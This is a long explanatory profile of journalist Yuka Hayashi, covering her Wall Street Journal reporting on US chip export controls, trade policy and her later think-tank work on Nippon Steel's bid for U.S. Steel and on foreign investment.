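# Yuka Hayashi: her career at The Wall Street Journal and her reporting on chip export controls

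## Who is Yuka Hayashi, and how did she come to cover trade in Washington?

Yuka Hayashi is a journalist and policy analyst from Tokyo who reported for The Wall Street Journal for two decades. She was a correspondent first in Japan and later in Washington, where she covered trade, the international economy and economic security, meaning the use of trade, investment and technology rules for national security. Her Washington coverage included US limits on the sale of advanced computer chips to China. She has since left the Journal and is now a vice president at The Asia Group, an advisory firm with offices in Washington and Tokyo, and a senior fellow at the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank.

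Hayashi studied economics at Waseda University in Tokyo and has a master's degree in journalism from Columbia University. She started in journalism at Reuters, according to *Yuka Hayashi*, a profile on the website of her current employer, The Asia Group. She also covered economic policy, business and finance for Dow Jones, the Journal's publisher, in New York and Tokyo.

### The Tokyo years

From 2004 to 2015 Hayashi was a Journal correspondent in her home city, covering a range of subjects. The Asia Group lists Japan's economy, its society and the geopolitics of East Asia, and the Progressive Policy Institute adds politics and culture.

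Hayashi spent a year covering the aftermath of the Fukushima nuclear accident. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi power station, on Japan's north-east coast, and three of its reactors melted down. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

### The move to Washington

According to The Asia Group, Hayashi then covered trade, economic security policy and the international economy from Washington under the Trump and Biden administrations. Hinrich Foundation's *Yuka Hayashi*, a shorter biography from an organisation that works on trade, describes her subject as "economic and trade policy" and includes the Obama administration as well as Trump's and Biden's.

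Both versions can be right. Barack Obama held office until January 2017, so a reporter who left Tokyo in 2015 could have covered his administration for a year or more. "Economic policy" is also much broader than trade. The simplest explanation is that Hayashi reached Washington under Obama, first covered other parts of economic policy, and took up trade under Trump. The Progressive Policy Institute gives this some support by saying that she "most recently" covered trade policy and the international economy for the paper. If so, she moved to trade between January 2017 and January 2021. This is an inference from three short biographies, none of which gives a year.

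By the end of that period she was covering more than trade, and in 2020 she also reported on how the pandemic was affecting small American companies. *Gerald Loeb Awards names finalists for 2021* (Roush, 2021), a post on a business journalism news site, lists her as a finalist for two Journal entries. She shared "Paycheck Protection Program Rollout", in the breaking news category, with Bob Davis, Ruth Simon, Peter Rudegeair, Heather Haddon and Andrew Duehren. She shared "How Covid Tore Apart Small Businesses", in the explanatory category, with Simon, Valerie Bauerlein, Davis and Rudegeair.

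The Paycheck Protection Program, which opened on 3 April 2020, was an emergency scheme in which banks and other lenders made government-backed loans to businesses. The government forgave a loan if the business used the money mainly to keep paying its staff. By July, Mainebiz (2020) reported, the Small Business Administration, which ran the program, had counted 4.9 million loans worth $521.2 billion, made through 5,460 lenders. The average loan was about $106,000. It was a domestic story about banks, shops and restaurants rather than tariffs or chips.

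Neither entry won. The Financial Times took the breaking news prize for its coverage of the collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, and Kiera Feldman of the Los Angeles Times took the explanatory prize, according to Roush (2021), in *Washington Post and FT both win three Loeb Awards*. Still, business journalists generally regard the Loebs as the top awards in their field, and the 2021 finalists were chosen from more than 465 entries. Hayashi was a finalist twice that year, both times as part of a team, and the list doesn't show what each member contributed.

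The Asia Group and the Hinrich Foundation also say that the National Press Club, a journalists' association in Washington, and the Society of American Business Editors and Writers (SABEW) have honoured her, but they don't give the story or year for either honour. The SABEW honour does not seem to be for her pandemic work, because SABEW's *2020 Best in Business Awards Honorees* does not include her.

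### What the trade beat involves

Several parts of the US government make trade policy, and a reporter covering it in Washington has to follow all of them. Two of them matter most for Hayashi's work.

The US Trade Representative (USTR) is both an official and the office that serves that official. The USTR negotiates the country's trade agreements and handles many cases involving tariffs, which are taxes on imports. Much of the job is diplomacy. In April 2023, Katherine Tai, President Biden's trade representative, visited Manila and then Tokyo. She met Japan's foreign minister to discuss making supply chains more secure, according to the Associated Press' *US trade rep seeks close economic security ties in Asia* (2023), and reviewed the state of negotiations on the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, the Biden administration's plan for closer economic ties across the region.

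The Commerce Department is the US ministry for business and trade. It also takes part in trade talks, and outsiders can find it hard to distinguish its role from the USTR's. Both agencies briefed reporters when the administration launched the Indo-Pacific framework in May 2022. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call on the Launch of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework* (2022), the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, speaks first about the plan's purpose, then the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and Tai cover the substance. A security official opening a trade briefing is a fair example of what economic security means in practice.

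Tariff disputes also involve both the USTR and the Commerce Department. President Trump had put a 25% tariff on imported steel in his first term, and Japan, a close ally, wanted it removed. On 7 February 2022 the two governments announced a compromise in which the United States would drop the tariff on a limited quantity of Japanese steel and Japan would take concrete steps against excess steelmaking capacity. The deal did not cover aluminium, which remained subject to a 10% tariff. Axios' *U.S. and Japan reach deal to end Trump-era steel tariffs* (2022) drew its account from senior officials at both agencies. The terms were narrower than the headline suggested, and much of trade reporting consists of finding such differences.

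### Export controls and licences

The Commerce Department runs export controls largely in-house, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An export control is a rule that forbids selling certain goods or technology abroad, or requires the seller to get government permission first, called an export licence.

A tariff raises the price of foreign goods at home, usually to protect domestic producers or to gain something in a negotiation. An export control instead stops a country's own companies from selling a product abroad, usually because it is "dual-use", with both commercial and military applications. Advanced chips are dual-use because the processors that run commercial AI systems can also be used by an army.

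An American company that wants to ship a processor to a customer in China has to know whether the item is on the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of dual-use goods, and whether the rules for that item require a licence for China. Even if they don't, the company may need a licence because of who the customer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other bodies that it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy, and a seller needs a licence to send them listed dual-use goods and some other items. A separate list covers military end users.

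The balance between these methods changed while Hayashi was in Washington. The first Trump administration relied mostly on the list of buyers, adding Chinese companies such as the telecoms manufacturer Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Biden administration added more names but also tightened controls on whole classes of technology and on China as a destination.

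Controls on named buyers are easy to understand but fairly easy to get around, because they apply only to the parts of a company and the subsidiaries that BIS has listed. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government and reportedly moved some of its research teams to Honor. BIS did not list Honor, so Honor could again license technology from American firms.

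US export controls can also apply to foreign companies. Under the foreign direct product rule, goods made abroad may be covered if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS widened the rule to cover any firm that used such tools to make chips for Huawei. A factory in Taiwan, for example, could need US permission to sell to a customer in China. This partly explains why foreign governments care so much about the decisions of BIS, a fairly small office in the Commerce Department.

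BIS can grant an export licence, refuse it or attach conditions, so a licence requirement is not necessarily a ban. BIS often judges applications case by case, but some rules set a presumption that it will approve or deny them. Its validated end-user programme also lets trusted recipients receive certain dual-use goods without individual licences. AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, stayed on that programme until December 2024. Two exporters facing what looks like the same control can therefore get quite different results.

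BIS takes a long time to prepare new controls, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the process may alert companies to what is coming and give Chinese buyers a chance to stockpile. Temporary general licences, which allow some sales to continue after a rule takes effect, can give them more time. A rule still in draft is therefore worth reporting for a newspaper, because chipmakers, their investors and their Chinese customers all have reason to act before the government publishes anything.

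Enforcement depends a good deal on sellers, whom BIS expects to watch for warning signs about a customer. But their liability depends on what they knew about the final use of the goods, and American officials have had trouble inspecting licensed users inside China. Successful cases can bring heavy penalties. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 and paid about $213 million over sales made between 2015 and 2021 to a Chinese military university that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015.

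The Biden administration negotiated with the Japanese and Dutch governments to bring their controls on chip-manufacturing equipment closer to its own, because one country's controls are less effective if the buyer can turn to a supplier in another. Hayashi had an obvious advantage in covering this subject because she had spent eleven years in Tokyo writing about the economy and East Asian geopolitics, though none of her biographies gives that posting as the reason she took up trade.

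A trade reporter would not necessarily have covered export controls. American governments had in the past treated them as a matter of national security and rejected Chinese efforts to bargain over them, while tariffs were always negotiable. That separation weakened in 2025, after Hayashi had left the Journal. In July, BIS dropped a licence requirement on sales of chip-design software to China after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. Some former US officials objected that the government was bargaining over security decisions to win trade concessions.

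## How did chip export controls become a central subject of her reporting?

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring American companies to get an export licence to sell China advanced computer chips and the equipment for making them. Hayashi already covered the department, and the new rules added artificial intelligence to her beat because AI developers use the restricted chips to train and run their models.

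The rules reversed nearly 30 years of US trade policy, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. They also gave the government a way to slow Chinese AI without restricting software or data. According to Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China*, American firms, above all Nvidia, designed most of the advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan made them with American software and Dutch and Japanese tools. Chinese developers could write their own algorithms but couldn't easily replace that supply chain. The Biden administration worried that AI from private Chinese companies would help China's military, intelligence and surveillance agencies.

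### How Nvidia kept selling to China

Under the October 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence only if it reached limits on both its processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. That speed matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips working together. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) gives the limits as a "total processing performance" of 4,800 and a transfer speed of 600 gigabytes a second.

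BIS calculates the first number by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16, or 4,992, just over the limit. Its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes a second, so it also reached the second limit and needed a licence.

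Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links, which ran at 400 gigabytes a second according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*. The A800 had the same processing score of 4,992, but its slower links kept it under the second limit, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. Nvidia had expected the restrictions to cost it about $400 million in a single quarter, and the A800 let it keep some of that business.

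An analyst quoted by ETCentric called the slower links a significant downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips. But BIS later decided that chips like the A800 offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, which meant its first rules had left a large gap.

### The Korean and Taiwanese plants

The equipment controls created a separate problem for American allies. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan all had plants in China that used American machines. The US government had exempted them for a year, and they needed to know what would happen after that.

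In June 2023 the Journal reported that chipmakers with plants in China would be able to keep and expand them. An index of technology news credits the story to Hayashi. It was based on remarks to an industry gathering by Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS. This was good news for the companies, which can spend billions of dollars on a plant and have to plan its equipment years ahead.

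The report remained accurate for about two years. In 2023 BIS exempted some foreign-owned plants in China from certain controls, according to the Congressional Research Service. Samsung and SK Hynix were in the validated end-user programme, so they did not need individual licences.

The second Trump administration withdrew that arrangement at the end of August 2025, when the Commerce Department decided that the companies would need licences to install American chipmaking equipment in their Chinese plants. SiliconANGLE's *US makes it harder for chipmakers to run fabs in China* (2025), drawing on Reuters, said the department would let the companies run their existing production lines but not upgrade equipment or add capacity. Shares in Lam Research, an American equipment maker, fell about 3.8% that day, and those of its rival Applied Materials fell 2.7%.

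The change took effect on 31 December 2025. Shortly before, the department reportedly gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences to bring in equipment during 2026, and TSMC received one for its Nanjing plant. The plants are still running, but they now depend on licences that Washington can reconsider every year.

### The report of new limits on AI chips

On 27 June 2023 the Journal reported that the Commerce Department might stop unlicensed sales of AI chips to China as early as July, and that the new limits would cover even Nvidia's A800. The story relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Fox Business' *US weighs new restrictions on AI chip exports to China*, and both the department and Nvidia declined to comment. That article and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Leads Selloff After Report of More US AI Chip Curbs* (2023) both credit the Journal without naming a reporter. Hayashi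 may have written or co-written the story, but neither article shows that she did.

Investors reacted before the US market opened the next day, with Nvidia down 4% and its rival AMD down 3.3%, according to Reuters' *Chip stocks smacked as U.S. mulls fresh curbs on AI access* (2023). Bloomberg reported that the falls had narrowed to 2.4% and about 1.6% by the opening. Nvidia finished the day 1.8% lower, according to Legal Insurrection (2023), a political blog. The reaction was stronger in China, where two suppliers of AI hardware, Inspur and Unisplendour, each fell 10%.

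These falls were modest for Nvidia, which earned about a fifth of its revenue in China. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said demand for advanced chips so far exceeded supply that new limits would not hurt its results in the near term.

The new rules came later than the Journal had indicated. Malay Mail (2023) reported that two sources expected an update by late July, though one warned that US actions involving China often run late. The rules came out on 17 October, almost four months after the Journal's story, and took effect on 16 November.

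The Journal was right on the main point, though. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that BIS was dropping its link-speed test. A chip now needed a licence if its processing performance alone was too high, so the A800's slower links no longer exempted it. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023), Nvidia told investors the same day that the rules covered the A100, the A800, the newer H100 and the H800, the version of the H100 made for China.

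BIS also tried to prevent the next workaround by adding a test of "performance density", which divides a chip's processing performance by its area. Yang and Shah (2023) pointed out in *U.S. Further Tightens Export Controls* that without this test, a company could sell smaller chips that each stayed below the limit and let the buyer combine them. For some chips just under the limits, a seller had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence.

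Besides restricting the A800, the October rules required licences for sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, covered more types of chipmaking equipment, and put 13 Chinese entities on the Entity List. BIS exempted chips for consumer use but wanted to be notified of sales of a few powerful gaming chips.

The June story had also said that President Biden was considering an order to limit American investment in China. He signed one later in 2023 that covered advanced chips and some kinds of AI.

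### The plan for cloud computing

A Chinese company that couldn't buy an A100 chip could still rent one over the internet from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. Because the chip stays in the provider's data centre, there is no shipment for an export control to stop.

On 4 July 2023 the Journal published "U.S. Looks to Restrict China's Access to Cloud Computing to Protect Advanced Technology". A Hoover Institution reading list (2023) credits the article to Hayashi and John D. McKinnon. They reported that the government was considering making American cloud companies get permission before serving Chinese customers who used their services to train AI models. *Biden administration reportedly plans to curb Chinese companies’ access* (Chan, 2023) attributes their information to people familiar with the situation. The Journal had mentioned the idea a week earlier in its story about the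 chip limits.

Hayashi and McKinnon also quoted Emily Weinstein of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security. Weinstein said it was "totally legal" for a Chinese company to use an A100 through any cloud provider. She suggested a narrower rule barring American providers from serving users connected with the military, security or intelligence services of China and other countries of concern.

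Other news organisations quickly picked up the story, but its effect on policy is harder to trace. In mid-July 2023, a bill in Congress proposed to bar support for the remote use of controlled chips in China or Macau, which went further than requiring permission. Later that year, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* argued against such a blanket ban, on the grounds that American cloud companies would lose customers while China built its own computing capacity or found it elsewhere. Cloud access also gives a government finer control than a physical sale, because the rules can single out the heaviest users and change as risks change.

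BIS never adopted the permission requirement that Hayashi and McKinnon described. Henshall (2023) reported in *What to Know About the U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports* that in October 2023 BIS only asked for public comments, including on whether to restrict cloud providers that sell computing capacity to Chinese firms. It came closest in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips intended partly to limit Chinese access to computing power through third parties, including cloud services. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

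The gap therefore remains, though the plan to close it has ended. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the cloud as "a largely unregulated channel" and cited a November 2025 Journal report about INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that was using around 2,300 chips remotely. The 2023 story accurately described what officials were considering, but it would have been wrong as a forecast.

### Chips as part of the trade beat

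The Commerce Department was also paying companies to make chips in the United States under the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022. The $280 billion law included about $39 billion in direct support for chip manufacturing. The department chose which companies received that money, and BIS decided what they could sell to China.

A company that took an American chip subsidy had to agree not to expand advanced chipmaking in China significantly for ten years, with some exceptions. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all later received subsidies, so both these terms and the export-control exemptions in the June 2023 story affected their Chinese plants.

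Hayashi's beat gave her good reason to follow chip export controls, but they were probably not central to her work. The two chip stories with her byline appeared within about a month of each other, and her biographies describe her Washington subjects as trade, economic security and the international economy. Chips seem to have been an important part of that coverage in 2023, alongside tariffs and trade negotiations.

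### The dispute over whether the controls work

American chip companies objected that the controls would cost them the Chinese market. Responding to the June 2023 report, Kress said that a ban on Nvidia's data-centre chips would mean "a permanent loss of opportunities" for American industry. After the October rules, the Semiconductor Industry Association accepted the need to protect national security but said that overly broad, unilateral controls would encourage foreign customers to look elsewhere.

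Chip companies pay for developing new products with revenue from current ones. If Chinese buyers turn to Chinese suppliers, American firms have less to spend on research and their new competitors have more. Nvidia had a commercial interest in making this argument, but independent researchers have also found costs. Asia Society cites an April 2024 New York Fed study, which concluded that export controls impose significant costs on the domestic firms that produce the protected technology.

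US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to Congressional Research Service figures that exclude sales through other countries. The decline fits the industry's complaint, but the totals alone don't show how much of the decline the controls caused.

Officials answered that security justified the cost. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the controls kept a "clear focus on military applications", and BIS promised to limit unintended effects on trade. BIS argued that advanced AI could speed up military planning and logistics, aid electronic warfare, and support surveillance that violates human rights. Officials also pointed to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of turning commercial technology to military use. On that view, a sale isn't safe just because the buyer is a private company.

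CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* found that the export controls had mixed results. They had limited China's access to equipment for making the next generation of chips, but had also coincided with more Chinese investment in advanced chips and a smaller market share for American firms.

The strongest evidence for the controls concerns hardware. In testimony prepared for a November 2025 congressional hearing, McGuire (2025) said American AI chips were about five times better than China's best and that manufacturers produced them in much greater quantity. He argued that limits on chipmaking equipment were the best way to keep that lead. But a lead in chips is not the same as a lead in AI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) found that the controls had raised the cost of developing AI in China, but suggested they may also have made open models more attractive,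 because users can run and adapt them on their own computers.

It is also hard to know how much of China's investment in chips is a response to the controls. In 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules, Beijing set a goal of leading the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030. The controls may have added urgency to that effort.

The second Trump administration has accepted part of the industry's case. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, another chip that Nvidia had modified for China, and in August it approved them on condition that the government receive 15% of the proceeds. AMD got similar terms for its MI308. Supporters of such sales say they could keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while critics say they meet a need that China cannot yet meet itself. The payments raised a legal question, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports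 and a law bars BIS from charging fees for licences.

### The controls in 2026

The most advanced American chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell series, remain off limits to China, but the rules for the previous generation are looser. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that BIS would consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The H200 has roughly three times the A800's score for processing performance, so the government can now approve a much more powerful chip than the one it stopped in 2023. Sellers must confirm that the chips are not for military use, and cloud providers that receive them must have checks against unauthorised access, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Institute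 for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the policy could allow exports of up to one million chips. BIS has tightened other rules. According to TrendForce's *U.S. Moves to Block AI Chip Exports to Overseas Chinese Units* (2026), it moved on 31 May 2026 to stop sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, a route it had already tried to close in October 2023.

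## What has she done and argued since leaving the Journal?

Hayashi left the Journal between July 2023, when she co-wrote its story on cloud computing, and June 2024, when the Progressive Policy Institute published her first report. She probably left late in that period. Gresser (2024), in *Trade Fact of the Week*, called her a "newly-minted" senior fellow on 12 June 2024, and her report cites web pages she accessed in May. According to her biographies, she also spent two decades at the paper, which would run to about 2024 if she joined as a Tokyo correspondent in 2004.

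The Journal reorganised its Washington bureau during the same period. On 1 February 2024 its editor in chief, Emma Tucker, told staff in a memo that the Washington business team and the Washington-based US–China team were closing (reprinted in Roush, 2024, *WSJ editor Tucker on DC layoffs*). Tucker wrote only that "various teams in the newsroom" would take over their stories. An enlarged finance team under Marie Beaudette in New York would cover economics, and the Washington reporters on the Federal Reserve would report to her. The Washington bureau, under Damian Paletta, would concentrate on politics, policy, defence, law, intelligence and national security. Tucker didn't mention trade or export controls, though either could fit under several of those headings.

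The Journal let nearly 20 people go, according to The Daily Beast's *The Wall Street Journal Slashes D.C. Staff in Newsroom Shake-Up*. Tucker's memo doesn't name them, and none of Hayashi's biographies explains why she left. She left around the time of the cuts, but that isn't evidence that they affected her.

### Her posts since 2024

The Progressive Policy Institute began in 1989 as a think tank for the New Democrats, the moderate Democrats associated with Bill Clinton. It is a non-profit that relies on donations, and Hayashi's first report doesn't name a sponsor. Her research areas there are international trade, economic security and US relations with East Asia.

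By February 2025 she had also joined The Asia Group, which advises paying clients. She oversees the Japan team's research and analysis in Washington and Tokyo, and her job includes making the material easy for clients to understand. Her colleagues include David Boling, who negotiated with Japan for the USTR, and Akihiro Tsuchiya, a former senior official at Japan's finance ministry. The team's web page, *Japan*, lists her as senior vice president, while her own profile lists her as vice president. The higher title is probably the current one, since the team page mentions Tsuchiya's arrival in January 2026.

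Hayashi is also co-chair of the Washington region of the U.S.-Japan Council, according to The Asia Group. The council is a non-profit that promotes ties between people in the two countries and raises money from members, donors and sponsors.

She has published little under her own name since leaving the Journal. The Progressive Policy Institute lists two reports, from June and September 2024, and the press releases that announced them. The Hinrich Foundation has a profile of her but lists no articles. This may be because most of a consultancy's research goes to its clients.

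### The case for Nippon Steel's bid

Hayashi's *Behind Japan’s U.S. Steel Bid*, published on 12 June 2024, argued that the United States should welcome Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel. Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, had offered $14.1 billion for the company in December 2023. President Biden had said U.S. Steel should stay in American hands, and the United Steelworkers union opposed the sale.

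Her argument starts with Japan's population, which the government expects to fall from 126.6 million in 2020 to 87 million by 2070. A smaller population buys fewer cars and houses, and Japanese demand for steel is already about 40% below its 1990 peak. Nippon Steel therefore planned to close five of its 15 furnaces in Japan while raising its worldwide capacity from 66 million to 100 million tons a year. Toyota had already shifted toward foreign markets. In 1990 it sold about as many vehicles in Japan as abroad, but by 2023 it sold 1.7 million at home and 8.6 million abroad.

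Hayashi concluded that Nippon Steel's bid was a search for customers, unlike the Japanese expansion of the 1980s, which had alarmed Americans because it came from a rising economic rival. She expected companies from other ageing countries to follow. This argument is the most original part of the report. It explains well why Nippon Steel wanted to buy, but it doesn't show that Americans would gain from selling.

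She based this argument mainly on competition with China, which made 54% of the world's crude steel in 2023 and had six of the ten largest steelmakers. Chinese subsidies had helped create a glut that threatened producers everywhere, and an allied company could bring U.S. Steel money and technical skill. Nippon Steel had done this in the 1980s, when it formed a joint venture with Inland Steel, a struggling Chicago company, and they built two modern plants in Indiana. In 2014 it and ArcelorMittal bought a mill in Calvert, Alabama, which they were spending $775 million to expand when Hayashi wrote. She expected workers without college degrees to benefit most from such investment.

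David McCall, president of the United Steelworkers, set out the union's case against the sale in October 2024 in *Here’s why the United Steelworkers oppose Nippon’s takeover of U.S. Steel*. According to The Japan Forum on International Relations, McCall doubted that Nippon Steel would keep to the existing labour agreements. Hayashi had noted the company's promise to honour them, but that wouldn't reassure someone who doubted the promise. The 10,000 jobs she said would be lost to furnace closures in Japan could also worry a steelworker. But Nippon Steel had a reason to shrink in Japan that didn't apply in America, and the Calvert expansion is some evidence that it treated the two markets differently.

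Biden and Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio also objected on national security grounds. Hayashi agreed that the government was right to consider security, but she found it hard to see Japanese ownership as a threat, because Japan is a close ally whose companies already make more than a third of Boeing's 787 and many parts of the iPhone. She wanted the government to keep screening investors and to strengthen the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks. Its caseload had risen from 249 filings in 2018 to 440 in 2022.

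By September the press was reporting that Biden would soon block the sale. Hayashi's second report, *The U.S. Wants Manufacturing to Drive Growth. Foreign Friends Can Help* (2024), pointed out that presidents had used the CFIUS process to block only eight deals, nearly all with Chinese-owned buyers. She warned that stopping a company from a close ally, with no clear link to China, could damage the committee's credibility. But by her own account, Congress first gave presidents this power in 1988 in response to investment in American technology by Japan, which was also an ally.

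Biden blocked the sale in January 2025. The two companies sued, alleging that politics had decided the outcome in advance. In a statement that Hayashi did not sign, the Progressive Policy Institute said the administration owed the country a better explanation. President Trump first said that Nippon Steel could invest in U.S. Steel but not buy it, then ordered a new CFIUS review in April. By 20 May, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute, news reports said Nippon Steel had raised its promised investment to $14 billion, on top of the purchase price. The sale went through in June 2025, with the US government holding a "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions.

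Hayashi wrote in June 2024 that it was hard to see the wisdom of any response other than embracing the bid. The sale went ahead, as she wanted, but a year of resistance seems to have led the buyer to make much larger commitments. It also brought a degree of government control that she hadn't proposed.

### Foreign investment and American factories

The September report also made a broader case for "friend-shoring", a term Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, used for moving supply chains to trusted countries. Hayashi argued that the United States should be one of the places those supply chains move to. In the press release, *New PPI Report Highlights Role of Foreign Direct Investment* (2024), she called encouraging investment from friendly countries "a smart strategy" for strengthening American manufacturing.

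Foreign-owned companies employed 7.9 million people in the United States in 2021, or 6.2% of private-sector workers, but accounted for 17.3% of private spending on property, plant and equipment and 13.3% of spending on research. Hayashi's main example is Honda, which began in Ohio with a $25 million motorcycle plant and 64 workers and now has 15,000 workers at five plants in the state. Japanese drug companies more than tripled their American workforce between 2015 and 2021, to 33,000. She suggested that such investment could also reduce American dependence on Chinese medicines.

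These figures are better evidence for welcoming foreign investors in general than for the steel deal. Honda built new factories and hired workers for them. When a foreign company buys an American one, the existing workers are added to the foreign-owned total even if the deal creates no jobs. Hayashi notes that employment at foreign-owned companies in Michigan grew by 28% between 2016 and 2021 while the state's private payroll shrank, but some of that growth could have come from acquisitions. For a company like U.S. Steel, the benefit depends on what the buyer invests afterwards.

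Her evidence on pay is also mixed, as the report openly shows:

| Industry, 2021 | Foreign-owned companies | All companies |
|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | $97,490 | $95,509 |
| Chemicals, including drugs | $148,885 | $135,565 |
| Food, drink and tobacco | $79,893 | $69,690 |
| Cars | $81,094 | $82,964 |

The figures are average yearly compensation per worker, including pension and insurance contributions. The overall advantage is only about 2%. Foreign carmakers are an exception and pay about 2% less than the industry average, which matters because cars account for more than half of Japanese manufacturers' sales from their American operations.

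Unions complain that foreign carmakers choose southern states where organising is difficult. Hayashi wrote that "the critics have a point", but added that Ohio, Illinois and California, all friendlier to unions, were among the top five states for Japanese investment. However, Honda set up in Ohio without a union, and the United Auto Workers failed to organise its workers there, so a plant in a union-friendly state may not satisfy the unions either. Hayashi also suggested that confrontational labour relations had hurt the quality of American cars.

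Hayashi also warned that American policy was discouraging investors. New foreign investment averaged $256 billion a year from 2016 to 2023, after a record $440 billion in 2015. Economists partly blamed Trump's protectionist turn for the decline, but the pandemic and changes in corporate accounting also contributed. In her June report, she had acknowledged that no other Japanese company had publicly cited Nippon Steel's treatment as a reason to cut back its plans.

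### Tariffs and trade with Japan

Hayashi's clearest criticism of a tariff concerns the 25% tax on imported light trucks, which is about sixty years old. She argued in the September report that this protection made Detroit's carmakers less competitive in small, fuel-efficient cars, because it let them concentrate on profitable pickups and large SUVs and leave the small-car market to foreign companies.

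A defender of tariffs could use other parts of the same report. Japanese carmakers began building cars in America in the 1980s partly to get around import quotas, so trade barriers helped bring about the factories that Hayashi presents as a success. Her evidence doesn't show whether those barriers were worth the higher prices American car buyers paid.

Her next dated public comment came after Shigeru Ishiba, then Japan's prime minister, met Trump in Washington on 7 February 2025 and promised to raise Japanese investment in the United States to $1 trillion. Hayashi told Bloomberg that Ishiba "hit a home run" by stressing what Japan could do for Trump's "America First" agenda, according to The Asia Group's *TAG Vice President Yuka Hayashi Comments on Ishiba-Trump Summit to Bloomberg*. She said he had given other countries a template for dealing with a transactional president, and she also credited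 his praise of Trump, including for surviving an assassination attempt. Her comments were about diplomatic tactics and don't show what she thought of Trump's trade policy.

The tactics had limited results at first. Transport Topics' *Trump Tariffs to Raise Bar to Invest in US, JETRO Says* reported that Japan's investments had not won it an exemption from Trump's tariffs. The two governments announced a deal on 22 July 2025, in which Japan promised $550 billion of investment and better access for some American goods. In return, the United States agreed to cut its general tariff on Japanese goods from 25% to 15% and its car tariff from 27.5% to 15%, according to CSIS's *New Documents Reveal Next Steps for U.S.-Japan Trade Deal*. Hayashi was partly right, since offering investment did eventually help Japan get lower tariffs. But the car tariff had been 2.5% before Trump raised it, and a friendly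 summit was not nearly enough to restore that rate.

### Export controls and AI

Hayashi's two reports mention chip export controls only in passing. In June 2024 she wrote that Japanese toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron were critical to Washington's effort to limit China's access to high-end chips, and cited her own Journal story of 29 January 2023 on a Japanese and Dutch agreement to restrict equipment exports. So she was covering the controls at least four months before her reports on the Korean and Taiwanese plants and on cloud computing.

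Hayashi wrote that the United States should keep important technology from reaching rivals such as China, but she was discussing foreign investment, where the worry is that a buyer will acquire a company's knowledge along with its factories. That view is compatible with thinking the limits on Nvidia's sales are too strict or too loose, and she took neither position in the reports.

Hayashi's discussion of the CHIPS and Science Act was about where companies make chips. She noted that TSMC, which supplied more than 90% of America's advanced chips, had received $6.6 billion in grants, while Intel had received $8.5 billion despite lagging behind TSMC in technology. She attributed the difference to Intel's larger investment plans and did not call it unfair. She mentioned AI only as one use for advanced chips, alongside iPhones.
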